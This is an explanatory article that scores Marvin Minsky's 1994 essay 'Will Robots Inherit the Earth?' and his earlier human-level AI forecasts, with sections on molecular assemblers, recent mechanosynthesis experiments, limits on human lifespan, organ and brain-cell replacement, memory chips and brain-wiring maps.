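# Marvin Minsky's 1994 forecast "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" and how it has fared

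## The 1994 essay and Minsky's earlier forecasts

In October 1994 *Scientific American* published *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an essay by the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky. He forecast that people would replace their bodies and then their brains with artificial parts, and that intelligent machines would inherit the earth as humanity's children. Minsky (1927–2016) was one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research. He built an early neural-network learning machine in 1951, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and argued in his book *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many specialised processes working together.

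### The argument

Minsky starts from two problems with human biology. Bodies wear out, and centuries of medicine have not raised the maximum age people reach. Brains learn slowly and must eventually reach their limits. He did not expect better medicine to fix either problem. Natural selection favours the genes of those who reproduce early, so it does little to make bodies last, and cells carry no plan of the whole body to check repairs against.

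Minsky's remedy was to replace the body's parts. Surgeons already replaced some failing organs, and he expected the rest to follow, since "hearts are merely clever pumps" and muscles and bones are motors and beams. The brain would have to be replaced piece by piece, because anyone who received a different brain would lose the knowledge and processes that make up their identity. Minsky suggested transplanting cultured fetal cells where tissue had worn out, then attaching new devices, perhaps through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two halves. He expected that engineers would eventually find a way to replace every part.

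To do that without losing the person, they would need to know how each synapse (the junction where one nerve cell signals another) relates to the two cells it joins, and how it responds to the hormones and other chemicals around it. Minsky thought this was less hopeless than it sounds. He argued that biological systems have generally evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside their smaller parts, so a copy needs to reproduce only enough of each part's function to have the right effects on the other parts.

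Minsky proposed using nanotechnology to make the trillion or more tiny components needed. He used the word more narrowly than most people do today, to mean building materials and machines by placing each atom and molecule exactly where the designer wants it. He thought that enough machines building this way could make a brain's worth of parts in minutes.

Minsky thought it obvious that "we will be making ourselves into machines", and he saw no sense in asking whether machines would then replace "us". He preferred to call intelligent machines "mind-children", the roboticist Hans Moravec's term for them as humanity's descendants. In the essay the term covers both people whose brains have been replaced with artificial parts and new minds that engineers build from scratch, choosing what they know at the start. Minsky moves between the two without clearly separating them and gives the same answer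 for both, that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". Anyone judging the forecast has to treat the two separately, because engineers could build new minds without ever learning to replace an existing one.

Much of the essay answers the objection that machines can never think because they lack some essential ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul. Minsky replied that every supposed proof of this assumes what it sets out to prove, and that thinking has many ingredients anyway. He argued that people think well because they switch to another method when one fails, whereas a typical program of 1994 represented its knowledge in only one way and broke down when that way failed. If a machine had several representations and higher-level processes to supervise them, he wrote, an observer "would certainly think it was conscious". His forecast that robots will inherit the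 earth depends on building such a machine, which in turn depends on a discovery that nobody had yet made. Minsky introduced it with the words "When we discover how these societies work", meaning the societies of processes in the brain.

### Dates in the essay

The essay gives a rough timeframe for only two of its predictions. Minsky wrote that "in a decade or so" a single computer chip should hold three billion bits, his estimate of what a person could memorise in a hundred years of steady study. He also wrote that "in the decades to come" new fabrication machines would make it possible to build something with a trillion components in minutes.

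The essay's other forecasts are less specific about timing. Minsky writes that people will "eventually" replace their brains entirely, that nanotechnology should "someday" fit a lifetime's memories into a package the size of a pea, and that parents could "someday" compose their children by design. Other forecasts are conditional, such as that nanotechnology should supply replacement bodies and brains "once we know what we need to do". Minsky calculates how fast self-copying machines would multiply, but he counts from the day the first one exists.

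Minsky gives no date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with the general intellectual abilities of an ordinary person, or for robots inheriting the earth. His phrase "in the decades to come" applies only to the factory. He says that nobody in 1994 could have copied a brain part by part "even with the necessary knowledge", and he does not guess when that knowledge might arrive.

*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* exists in two versions, the magazine article and Minsky's own online text, which MIT's server carried under a heading that describes it as the article "with some minor revisions". Both give the same two time references, but one verb makes the online forecast stronger. The printed article says that atomically precise products "could lead to computers as small as synapses", where the online text has "will". Minsky did not record which wording came first, so the magazine's editors may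 have softened his sentence or he may have hardened it later. He did revise at least one article after publication, since the list of his writings at MIT marks a 1992 article as revised in July 1995. The printed "could" is the fairer version to hold him to, because it is what the magazine's readers saw.

Four verdicts are enough for scoring statements like these:

- **Met**: the thing happened as forecast.
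- **Missed**: the date passed without it.
- **Open**: it has not happened, but no date has passed.
- **Unscorable**: the wording is too vague to judge.

Without a date, the essay's central claims can never earn a "missed". Minsky had been less careful in earlier decades.

### Forecasts of human-level AI, 1961 to 1987

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) studied the lessons of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and traced many of them to their original sources. He supplies the wording of Minsky's statements from 1961, 1967 and 1981. The 1970 statement comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by the journalist Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine. The 1987 exchange comes from Stewart Brand's book *The Media Lab*, as quoted by the programmer Jocelyn Ireson-Paine in *Consciousness is not a Window*.

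| Date | Wording | Implied deadline | Verdict | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky's death in January 2016 | Missed, though "may" softens it | Muehlhauser |
| 1967 | Within a generation, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | About 1992 to 1997 | Missed | Muehlhauser |
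| 1970 (disputed) | In "three to eight years", a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, if Minsky said it | Darrach |
| 1981 | "Four to 400 years", quoting John McCarthy | 1985 to 2381 | Open | Muehlhauser |
| 1987 | "Between 100 and 500 years" | 2087 to 2487 | Open | Ireson-Paine |

Minsky was 33 when he made the 1961 forecast, and he introduced it by calling himself "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" of the work. "Our lifetime" most naturally includes his own. A generous reader could extend it to the lifetimes of the youngest people who heard him, some of whom are still alive in 2026, and the forecast would then remain open.

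In a panel discussion from the same year, which Muehlhauser also quotes, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if only it had more memory. He was ready to bet that it could eventually read handwriting faster than a human. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A Samsung phone from the mid-2010s is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

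The 1967 forecast has no such hedge. Minsky said he was "convinced", and added that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The strongest evidence against this forecast comes from his own 1994 essay, where he wrote that human thought has many ingredients and that every machine yet built "is missing dozens or hundreds of them".

Others shared Minsky's early optimism. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the field's early excesses had made them cautious.

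Minsky's later estimates fit that change. The 1981 range was a joke borrowed from McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, who had told a reporter in 1977 that the job would take "five to 500 years" and needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. The Alicia Patterson Foundation reported that Minsky used the same kind of line with a paying audience at an AI conference, saying he expected people to understand intelligence, and so grow contemptuous of it, "in the next ten or a thousand years". A range that wide is nearly an admission of ignorance, and the forecast counts as open only because the range has an end.

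In 1984, companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank told *Fortune* that these programs mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computing had made practical. They said real advances would have to wait for new ideas in programming.

In *The Media Lab*, Brand asked when machine intelligence would catch up with human intelligence and go "rolling on past". "Yeah," Minsky answered. "Between 100 and 500 years." Unlike in the older forecasts, the earliest date in this one is still in the future, so it would also be wrong if a machine overtook people before 2087. Given AI's abilities in 2026, that is now the more likely way for it to fail.

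### The quotation in *Life*

The 1970 statement is by far the most famous of the five and the least secure. The article, about a wheeled robot called Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, appeared in the issue of 20 November 1970, according to the contents page of *Life* (1970). Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" of a machine, three to eight years off, that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have powers beyond calculation. (Muehlhauser's transcription mistakenly has the slightly weaker "be able to educate itself".) The forecast is still cited as a plain failure. The entry *Marvin Minsky* at Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, lists it as closed and incorrect because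 no general intelligence existed by 1978.

Two historians of AI report that Minsky denied the quotation at the time. Pamela McCorduck wrote that he composed a long rebuttal. Daniel Crevier wrote that he "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter against the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser, who collected these accounts, listed among his unanswered questions whether anyone still has the rebuttal and what Minsky wrote in it.

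There are good reasons to distrust Darrach apart from the denial. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He told readers that Shakey, with the right equipment and basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from the earth, though according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor. Testimony from Bert Raphael, one of the scientists who ran the project, is much more damaging. The article opens with an eyewitness account of Shakey rolling down a corridor, inspecting one room after another, finding a ramp, pushing it against a platform, driving up and shoving a block off. Raphael told McCorduck that the team was changing computers during the whole of Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. He added that many direct quotations in the piece were imaginary or out of context. If Darrach invented the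 demonstration, he may well have invented the disputed quotation too.

Darrach also claimed wide support for the forecast. He wrote that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful", but that "give us 15 years" was a common remark and all of them agreed that such a machine would come. A survey of 67 British and American computer scientists two years later makes it hard to believe that the field as a whole was this optimistic. Only 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years.

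Some evidence points the other way. Moravec later recalled that when McCarthy started the Stanford laboratory in 1963, he hoped to have a machine with full human intelligence within ten years, which Moravec said had seemed plausible then. A figure like three to eight years was therefore not unthinkable in Minsky's circle. Minsky also liked to provoke. The science journalist John Horgan recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (2026) that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate pleaded with him to ask whether Minsky meant what he said: "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it." Minsky could have casually given an extreme number in conversation and been appalled to see it in a magazine.

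Minsky's account of what he believed in 1970 doesn't settle it. In the 1997 interview he said he had held to "realism", in the form of McCarthy's line about four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that line is the 1981 article, and the earliest record of McCarthy saying anything like it is from 1977. Minsky may have attributed a later view to himself in 1970.

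He seems to have done something similar when recalling his work in the 1960s as an adviser to Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Long afterwards he told Web of Stories, an archive of recorded reminiscences, that he had doubted whether the computers of 2001 would understand what they were saying very well, and that this had turned out to be true. That doubt is hard to reconcile with his 1967 prediction that the main problem would be substantially solved within a generation.

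It is not certain that Minsky made the forecast in the quotation. His denial doesn't show that he was cautious in 1970, and the undisputed 1967 sentence is enough to show that he was overconfident.

### *The Turing Option*

The year 2023 is also often associated with Minsky because it is the setting of *The Turing Option*, a 1992 thriller he wrote with the science-fiction author Harry Harrison. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Minsky, Marvin* describes the novel's human protagonist as augmented by AI and moving towards a posthuman condition.

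Minsky discussed the book with the composer Otto Laske (1991) in *A Conversation with Marvin Minsky*. He said that Harrison did most of the plot and characters, "while I invented new brain science and AI technology for the next century". When Laske remarked that he might just live to see 2023, Minsky replied that "if the ideas of the story come true", anyone who lived until then might have the chance to live forever. He said the book was about ways to read out the contents of a person's brain and load them into more reliable hardware, free from decay and disease, "if you have enough money".

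Minsky's forecast was conditional, but the Afflictor blog post *The Book Is About Ways To Read Out The Contents* left out the "if" and said that in 1992 Minsky "believed" people would be able to download their brains by 2023. The interview took place on 23 January 1991, not in 1992, according to the excerpts published in *AI Magazine* in September 1992 as *A Conversation with Marvin Minsky* (Minsky and Laske, 1992).

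Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. According to a review in the Los Angeles Times (1992), the novelists found this "a bit too soon" and so chose 2023. That makes the year a deliberately chosen setting for a story, and it would be a mistake to count it as a missed prediction, particularly as Minsky had told Brand a few years earlier to expect a wait of at least a century.

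### Why the essay has no deadline

The 1994 essay appears to complete Minsky's gradual move away from giving dates. He first gave timescales of a lifetime and a generation, then ranges spanning several centuries, and finally no figure for human-level AI. He remained enthusiastic, however. By Horgan's account, he said in May 1993 that humans would "soon" create machines able to surpass them as scientists, but "soon" is Horgan's paraphrase, and Horgan reports no year.

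We can only infer why Minsky left dates out. He may have learned caution from the 1960s, as much of the field had, and the *Life* affair gave him reason to be wary of numbers in magazines. The essay supports a different explanation, that he thought the field still lacked a necessary idea, and nobody can predict the year of a discovery. He wrote "when we discover how these societies work", which is consistent with his earlier remark to *Fortune* that advances must wait for breakthroughs.

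A less flattering possibility is that Minsky left out his last published estimate, a wait of one to five centuries, because it would have made the essay sound much less urgent. He told his readers in 1994 that the necessary sciences were "already in the making" and that "it is time to consider what this new world will be like".

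## Machines that build atom by atom

Minsky's replacement brains depend on a machine that nobody has built. Minsky called it "a general-purpose assembly machine that operates on atomic scales", and it is usually known as a molecular assembler. The idea came from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In his talk *Virtual Molecular Reality*, Minsky (1995) recalled signing Drexler's MIT doctoral thesis, which became the 1992 textbook *Nanosystems*.

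Most manufacturing cuts, moulds or etches material in bulk, and each piece contains so many atoms that no two come out quite alike. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule, move it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and bring the two together until a bond formed. Making or breaking chosen bonds this way is called mechanosynthesis. In Eisenhart's (1992) interview *Nanotechnology*, Drexler compared the assembler to a digital computer. Just as a computer handles any kind of information by repeating simple operations on bits, an assembler would make almost any product, including another assembler, by repeating simple operations on molecules. Drexler said that the tools for this did not exist and would take "many years" to develop.

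### The arithmetic

Minsky wanted to show that the brain's number of parts was no obstacle. He imagined copying a machine with a trillion components, using a million construction machines that each build 1,000 parts a second. They would finish in about 17 minutes. Elsewhere in the essay he put the number of synapses in a brain at 100 trillion. At the same rate, building one part for each synapse would take about 28 hours, which is still fast enough for his purpose.

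The result depends much more on the size of a part, which Minsky did not specify. If each part contains a million atoms, each machine must place a billion atoms a second. According to Open Philanthropy's review of the field, Drexler's target in *Nanosystems* was upwards of a million operations a second for each device. At a million a second, with one atom per operation, Minsky's million machines would need about twelve days. A billion machines would bring the time back to 17 minutes.

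Minsky wrote that an assembler able to copy itself in a week could lead to a billion machines in less than a year. If every copy did the same, the number would double each week, reaching about a million after 20 weeks and 1.07 billion after 30. A week is slow compared with the factories Drexler proposed in *Nanosystems*, which could double themselves in under three hours.

The scheme works only if the machines can copy themselves, because one machine alone would be too slow. The columnist Dave Johnson calculated in *Tiny Futures* that a single machine placing 100 atoms a second would need about 200 trillion years to make 12 grams of diamond.

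Minsky's multiplication is correct, but he took the difficult engineering for granted, starting with a working assembler. Something would have to deliver a billion parts a second to the right machines in the right order. He suggested that the machines could build their own solar collectors, but those would supply only power, not raw material. Even if only one part in a million were faulty, a trillion-part brain would contain a million faulty parts. A brain might tolerate that, if Minsky was right that brains are insensitive to small details, but an assembler could pass a defect on to all its descendants. To build a brain, the machines would also need a design, and nobody knew enough to produce one.

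### An 80-year path

Minsky came closest to giving a date for the assembler in the talk, where he described an idea from his college days. He and his friends Tom Etter and Rollo Silver had thought of making a miniature machine shop, with lathes and milling machines, and using it to build another shop a tenth the size, which would build the next, and so on. They allowed a decade for each step. If the first shop was a metre across, Minsky said, "in just 80 years you would have an atomic-scale assembler".

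Minsky's figures are inconsistent. He said that a nanometre was ten steps away, but a metre is a billion nanometres, so reaching that scale takes nine tenfold reductions, or 90 years at ten years each. His 80 years allows only eight steps, ending with a shop ten nanometres across. He may have considered that small enough to count as atomic-scale.

To turn this into a calendar date, we need the date of the talk, which Minsky gave in November 1992, almost two years before the *Scientific American* essay. It was published in 1995 in Krummenacker and Lewis's *Prospects in nanotechnology toward molecular manufacturing*, the proceedings of the First General Conference on Nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, held that conference in Palo Alto on 11–14 November, according to its February 1993 newsletter. Wharton, in *Brave New Worlds*, wrote on 9 December 1992 that the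 conference had taken place "last month", and Eisenhart's article lists Minsky among the speakers.

Minsky said "40-odd years" had passed since he and his friends had the idea, which dates the idea to about 1950. Eighty years from then is about 2030, and nine full steps would end in about 2040. If the work had begun on the day of the talk, the dates would be 2072 and 2082.

He conceded that progress had fallen behind this schedule, under which engineers should by then have had a machine shop a tenth of a millimetre across. He hoped to catch up by skipping the intermediate sizes and building directly with atoms. He added that nobody had shown a foolproof way to make the first assembler, "but that is surely only a matter of time". The 80-year schedule was a thought experiment that assumed "all went well", so it would be unfair to judge 2030 as a forecast. Given that timescale, though, Minsky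 may have meant several decades when he wrote "in the decades to come" two years later.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of the assembler was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. In September 2001 he raised two objections in *Scientific American*. His "fat fingers" objection was that a machine would need many fingers to control all the atoms that take part in a chemical reaction at once, and fingers made of atoms are too thick to fit into the space. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it, so the finger couldn't release it.

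Drexler replied in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His proposed assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours and so need no separate handling. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's molecular machines, also work without fingers.

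Smalley responded to the comparison by saying that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler said that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes. These would bring chosen molecules together and keep all others apart, which he said would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list".

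Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's later objection was stronger because it concerned how often real reactions would succeed, and neither man had the experiments to settle that. According to Open Philanthropy, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such factories would achieve, and it recommended funding experiments. The Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible.

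### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, has now done experiments that bear directly on Smalley's objection. The Canadian government paid for part of the work. Ralph Merkle, who designed molecular machine parts with Drexler in the 1990s, is one of the scientists.

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny electric current that crosses the gap. It can also move atoms, but its operators rarely know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, so it is an unreliable chemical tool. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that reverses this arrangement. The workpiece is the moving probe, a piece of silicon with a clean, flat top tens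 of nanometres across. It faces another silicon surface with tall molecules scattered over it. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and, on top, a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. These molecules serve as both the microscope's tips and its tools.

To remove one hydrogen atom from the probe, the team used a voltage to strip the iodine cap from a molecule, which left its carbon pair highly reactive. They lined up the pair with the chosen hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical movement could drive the reaction. They then brought the surfaces 200 picometres (trillionths of a metre) closer and drew them apart, and repeated this, moving 50 picometres closer each time, until the image changed. Finally, they used a fresh molecule to inspect the result. The procedure removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. The team worked at 4.4 kelvin (about −269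 °C) in a vacuum with a base pressure below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ millibar, less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure.

Building something requires adding atoms as well. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same kind of molecule to deposit its carbon pair on silicon at 4 kelvin. They prepared each site by knocking two hydrogen atoms off the surface with pulses of voltage, and then made the transfer mechanically. They recorded their success rate at each stage of building two four-carbon chains side by side:

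| Stage | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair into a chain of four | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The longest chain they made had four carbon atoms. Their largest pattern was an X made of nine separate pairs, 18 atoms in all. They identified the products mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations. One detail in the simulated image of the four-carbon chain was missing from the real image, which they attribute to limited resolution. The identification remains indirect, though several other lines of evidence support it.

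These reactions work without water or an enzyme. They also avoid the sticky-fingers problem, because the tool lets go of its carbon. Theory only partly explains why. When the tool pulls back, the carbon's bond to either the tool or the silicon must break. In calculations on small model molecules, the bond to the tool was very slightly stronger, yet that bond is the one that usually breaks. A fuller simulation does reproduce the transfer. Designers of future tools will probably need a good deal of trial and error.

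Smalley's warning looks much more justified on bare silicon, which lacks the protective layer of hydrogen. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the same tool deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many of the other attempts, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead.

The team designed a different tool to do only that. They shortened the molecule's legs and replaced a germanium atom in its cage with carbon, which strengthened its hold on the carbon pair. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, about −196 °C. Even 100 straight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. They used the tool to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they removed it, a simple form of error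 correction.

Drexler was therefore right that mechanical positioning can control this kind of chemistry in a vacuum. Smalley's list has grown but is still short. The CBN tools can remove hydrogen or silicon, and add a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair. All three papers come from the same company, which has filed patents on the work. Blue and colleagues have not published their underlying data. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a cryonics website's account of the research, lists independent replication as still to be done. It also reports, from conference abstracts, that the company's next step is to place carbon groups that include hydrogen.

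### How far this is from an assembler

Each molecular tool in these experiments transfers its carbon pair once and is then used up. An assembler would need to reload its tools, or have a steady supply of new ones, and work without people checking each result. It would also have to build in three dimensions and with far more atoms. Drexler told Eisenhart that a typical molecular machine would contain thousands, millions or billions of atoms, whereas CBN's largest carbon pattern has 18. The microscope that made the pattern is a large conventional instrument, and none of the structures it has made can build other structures.

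Reliability is another obstacle. If each operation succeeds 93% of the time and errors are not corrected, a sequence of ten would succeed about half the time and a sequence of 100 less than once in a thousand. Speed may be a greater obstacle. One of Minsky's machines would make the 351 attempts in the table in about a third of a second.

People who know the field disagree about why progress has been slow. In the mid-2010s Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, told Open Philanthropy that a transformative version of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The physicist Richard Jones thought the main reason was that the science is hard. The CBN results give some support to both views, because a funded team aiming directly at mechanosynthesis achieved it, but built a chain of only four atoms.

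Minsky's forecast that new fabrication machines would make his trillion-part construction possible "in the decades to come" is **open**. Chipmakers already put trillions of transistors on a single silicon wafer, but they etch bulk material, the approach Minsky wanted nanotechnology to replace. Thirty-two years later, no one has built an assembler. Minsky didn't say how many decades it would take, though a reader in 1994 could fairly have expected more progress by now.

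## Replacing the body and the brain

Minsky expected people to start replacing parts of their bodies before molecular assemblers existed. The replacements he described begin with organs that surgeons could already transplant in 1994 and end with a wholly artificial brain, so there is evidence on the early steps, though the last is far off.

### The 115-year ceiling

Minsky justified the project with a claim about life span. Average lifetimes had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75 in the United States, he wrote, yet the survival curve for each period seemed to "terminate sharply near 115 years". (A survival curve shows what share of a population is still alive at each age.)

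This was out of date when it appeared. In October 1994 Jeanne Calment of Arles, France, was 119, and at least five other people had already lived past 115. Calment died in August 1997 at 122 years and 164 days, still the record. The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham of the United Kingdom, turned 117 in August 2026, according to ABC News' *World's oldest living person celebrates 117th birthday* (2026).

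Minsky was nearly right, though. Only 82 people with verified ages have ever passed 115, and only Calment has reached 120. In *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*, Medford and Vaupel (2019) gave her record about a one in five chance of lasting until 2050.

Researchers still dispute whether the human lifespan has a true limit. In *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, Robben and Kleinow (2026) used Belgian and Dutch registers covering 1.4 million people aged 90 and over. They fitted a curve to the ages people reached beyond 100 and calculated where it ends. In their model, the limit is 100 − σ/ξ, where σ measures how widely those ages spread and ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. The limit is finite if ξ is negative, as it was in both countries. For a widowed woman of Belgian origin living in an institution at 100, σ is about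 2.117 and ξ is −0.1354, so the limit is 100 + 2.117/0.1354, or 115.6 years. For a Belgian woman who never married and lived alone at 100, it is 123.3 years. The median limit is 117.6 years in Belgium and 117.7 in the Netherlands. Part of the gap between groups must reflect health, since frail people are more likely to move into institutions.

*Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that the risk of death stops rising after about age 109, and its best estimates usually implied no limit on lifespan. If there is a limit, it is probably around 130 years or higher.

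These results can be reconciled. Studies suggest that roughly half of very old people die each year. At that rate, only about one in 8,000 people who reach 109 would reach 122, so the survival curve would appear to stop even if lifespan had no limit.

Patricio and Missov (2026), in *Rescheduled, not redefined*, add that the age at which the risk of death levels off rose in twelve countries by about a quarter of a year with each birth year between the mid-19th century and 1910. They do not estimate a maximum life span, but this rise fits poorly with Minsky's picture of curves that all end at the same age.

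All of this depends on old birth records. *Red zones*, a 2025 critique of claims about unusually long-lived regions, describes Saul Newman's finding that the number of people recorded as reaching 110 fell by 80% when the United States introduced birth certificates. If many extreme ages are errors or frauds, Minsky's figure of 115 looks more plausible.

His deeper argument was that bodies would still wear out even if doctors cured every disease. In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) modelled one kind of wear, the mutations that build up in the body's cells. They imagined people who kept the death risk of a Swiss 30-year-old for life, which would give a median life span of 1,759 years. Adding only deaths from mutations cut this to 146 to 194 years. The brain and heart, whose cells mostly don't divide, limited life span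 most. A liver, which replaces its cells, could last for thousands of years.

The model supports Minsky's view that repairing ordinary diseases isn't enough, and suggests that biology might allow about twice the present life span. As a claim about the longest recorded life, his 115-year ceiling was already wrong when he made it. His forecast that people will "decide the length of our lives" is **open**.

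### Organs and nerve cells

If hearts are "merely clever pumps", as Minsky wrote, engineers should be able to build them. An Australian man lived for 100 days with a titanium heart before receiving a donor heart, according to Gesund.at's *Drei Monate mit Titanherz überlebt* (2025). The device, made by BiVACOR, pumps blood with a spinning rotor suspended by magnets.

Surgeons are also trying organs from animals. In early 2025 Tim Andrews received a kidney from a genetically modified pig. Kuta (2026) reports in *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive* that it kept him off dialysis for a record 271 days and was the first pig kidney to serve as a bridge to a human transplant. The researchers involved see this bridging role as a promising use for pig kidneys, Miller (2026) writes in *Pig kidney functions for record 271 days inside man awaiting human transplant*.

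Both patients needed the substitute only until a human organ was available. Minsky wanted permanent replacements for every part of the body. He said this would happen "eventually", so the forecast is **open**.

Minsky suggested grafts of fetal cells, grown in culture, for worn-out parts of the brain. The nearest modern equivalent is a treatment for Parkinson's disease, in which people lose the nerve cells that supply dopamine to circuits controlling movement. Two teams published early trials in *Nature* in April 2025. One, in the United States and Canada, grew dopamine-producing cells from embryonic stem cells and implanted them in twelve patients. The other, at Kyoto University, grew them from adult cells returned to an embryo-like state and treated seven patients.

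The grafts survived and made dopamine, and neither team found that the cells caused serious harm. In Kyoto, four of the six patients assessed for benefit moved better when off their medication. Neither trial compared the grafts with sham surgery. This matters because earlier grafts of fetal tissue had looked promising until controlled trials produced disappointing results.

Minsky said only that such grafts "might" work, and he is close to being right, but the verdict is **open** until a controlled trial succeeds. He accepted that new tissue would lack the old knowledge, but thought this might not matter much, because the brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places and could retrain the new part. The Parkinson's trials do not test that idea, because the grafts replace a chemical supply, which is much easier than replacing tissue that holds memories.

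### A lifetime's memory on one chip

Minsky took his estimate of human memory from Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at the research company Bellcore. Landauer had reviewed experiments in which people studied text, pictures, music or nonsense syllables and later took memory tests. Nobody retained more than about two bits a second over any long period. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.)

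At two bits per second, learning for twelve hours a day gives 86,400 bits a day. Over 100 years, the total is 3.16 billion bits, or about 395 megabytes. At that rate, memorising Shakespeare's complete works, which Minsky put at 130 million bits, would take just over four years.

Minsky predicted that the lifetime total would fit on a single chip "in a decade or so". Memory chips in volume production in 1994 commonly held about 16 million bits, so capacity would have to grow almost 190-fold, doubling every 16 months for ten years.

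This prediction is **met**. Samsung announced a flash memory chip holding four gigabits, or 4.3 billion bits, in September 2003, and one with twice the capacity a year later. It began mass production of four-gigabit flash in 2005. Flash storage is the natural test because Minsky was comparing the chip with a compact disc. A stricter test would use the faster chips that serve as computers' working memory, which reached four gigabits only in 2009.

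He also expected nanotechnology to "someday" fit this much storage into something the size of a pea. Memory cards smaller than a pea now hold thousands of times more. He was right about the size but wrong about the method, since chipmakers got there by etching bulk material.

None of this brings us much closer to copying a mind. Landauer measured what people could reproduce in a test, so his total leaves out how a brain recognises a face, chooses a word or decides which memory is relevant. Minsky admitted that nobody had a well-founded figure for skills such as painting or skiing, though he suspected that similar limits applied.

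A simple list of which cells the brain's 100 trillion synapses join would need roughly 7.4 quadrillion bits, more than two million times Landauer's total. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion cells takes 37 bits, so naming the two cells that a synapse joins takes 74. A more compact format would shrink the list, but it would still leave out how strong each synapse is and what it does.

### What a copy of a brain needs

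Minsky held that replacing a brain would require knowing how each synapse relates to the two cells it connects and how it responds to its chemical surroundings. But he thought a copy could leave out most of the detail, because a working brain cannot depend on it.

Researchers have made impressive progress in mapping the brain's wiring. To make a connectome, a map of nerve cells and the synapses between them, researchers cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and use software to trace each cell from slice to slice. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 nerve cells and about 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Minsky's figure of 100 trillion synapses for a human brain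 is about 190,000 times the number in that piece of mouse brain.

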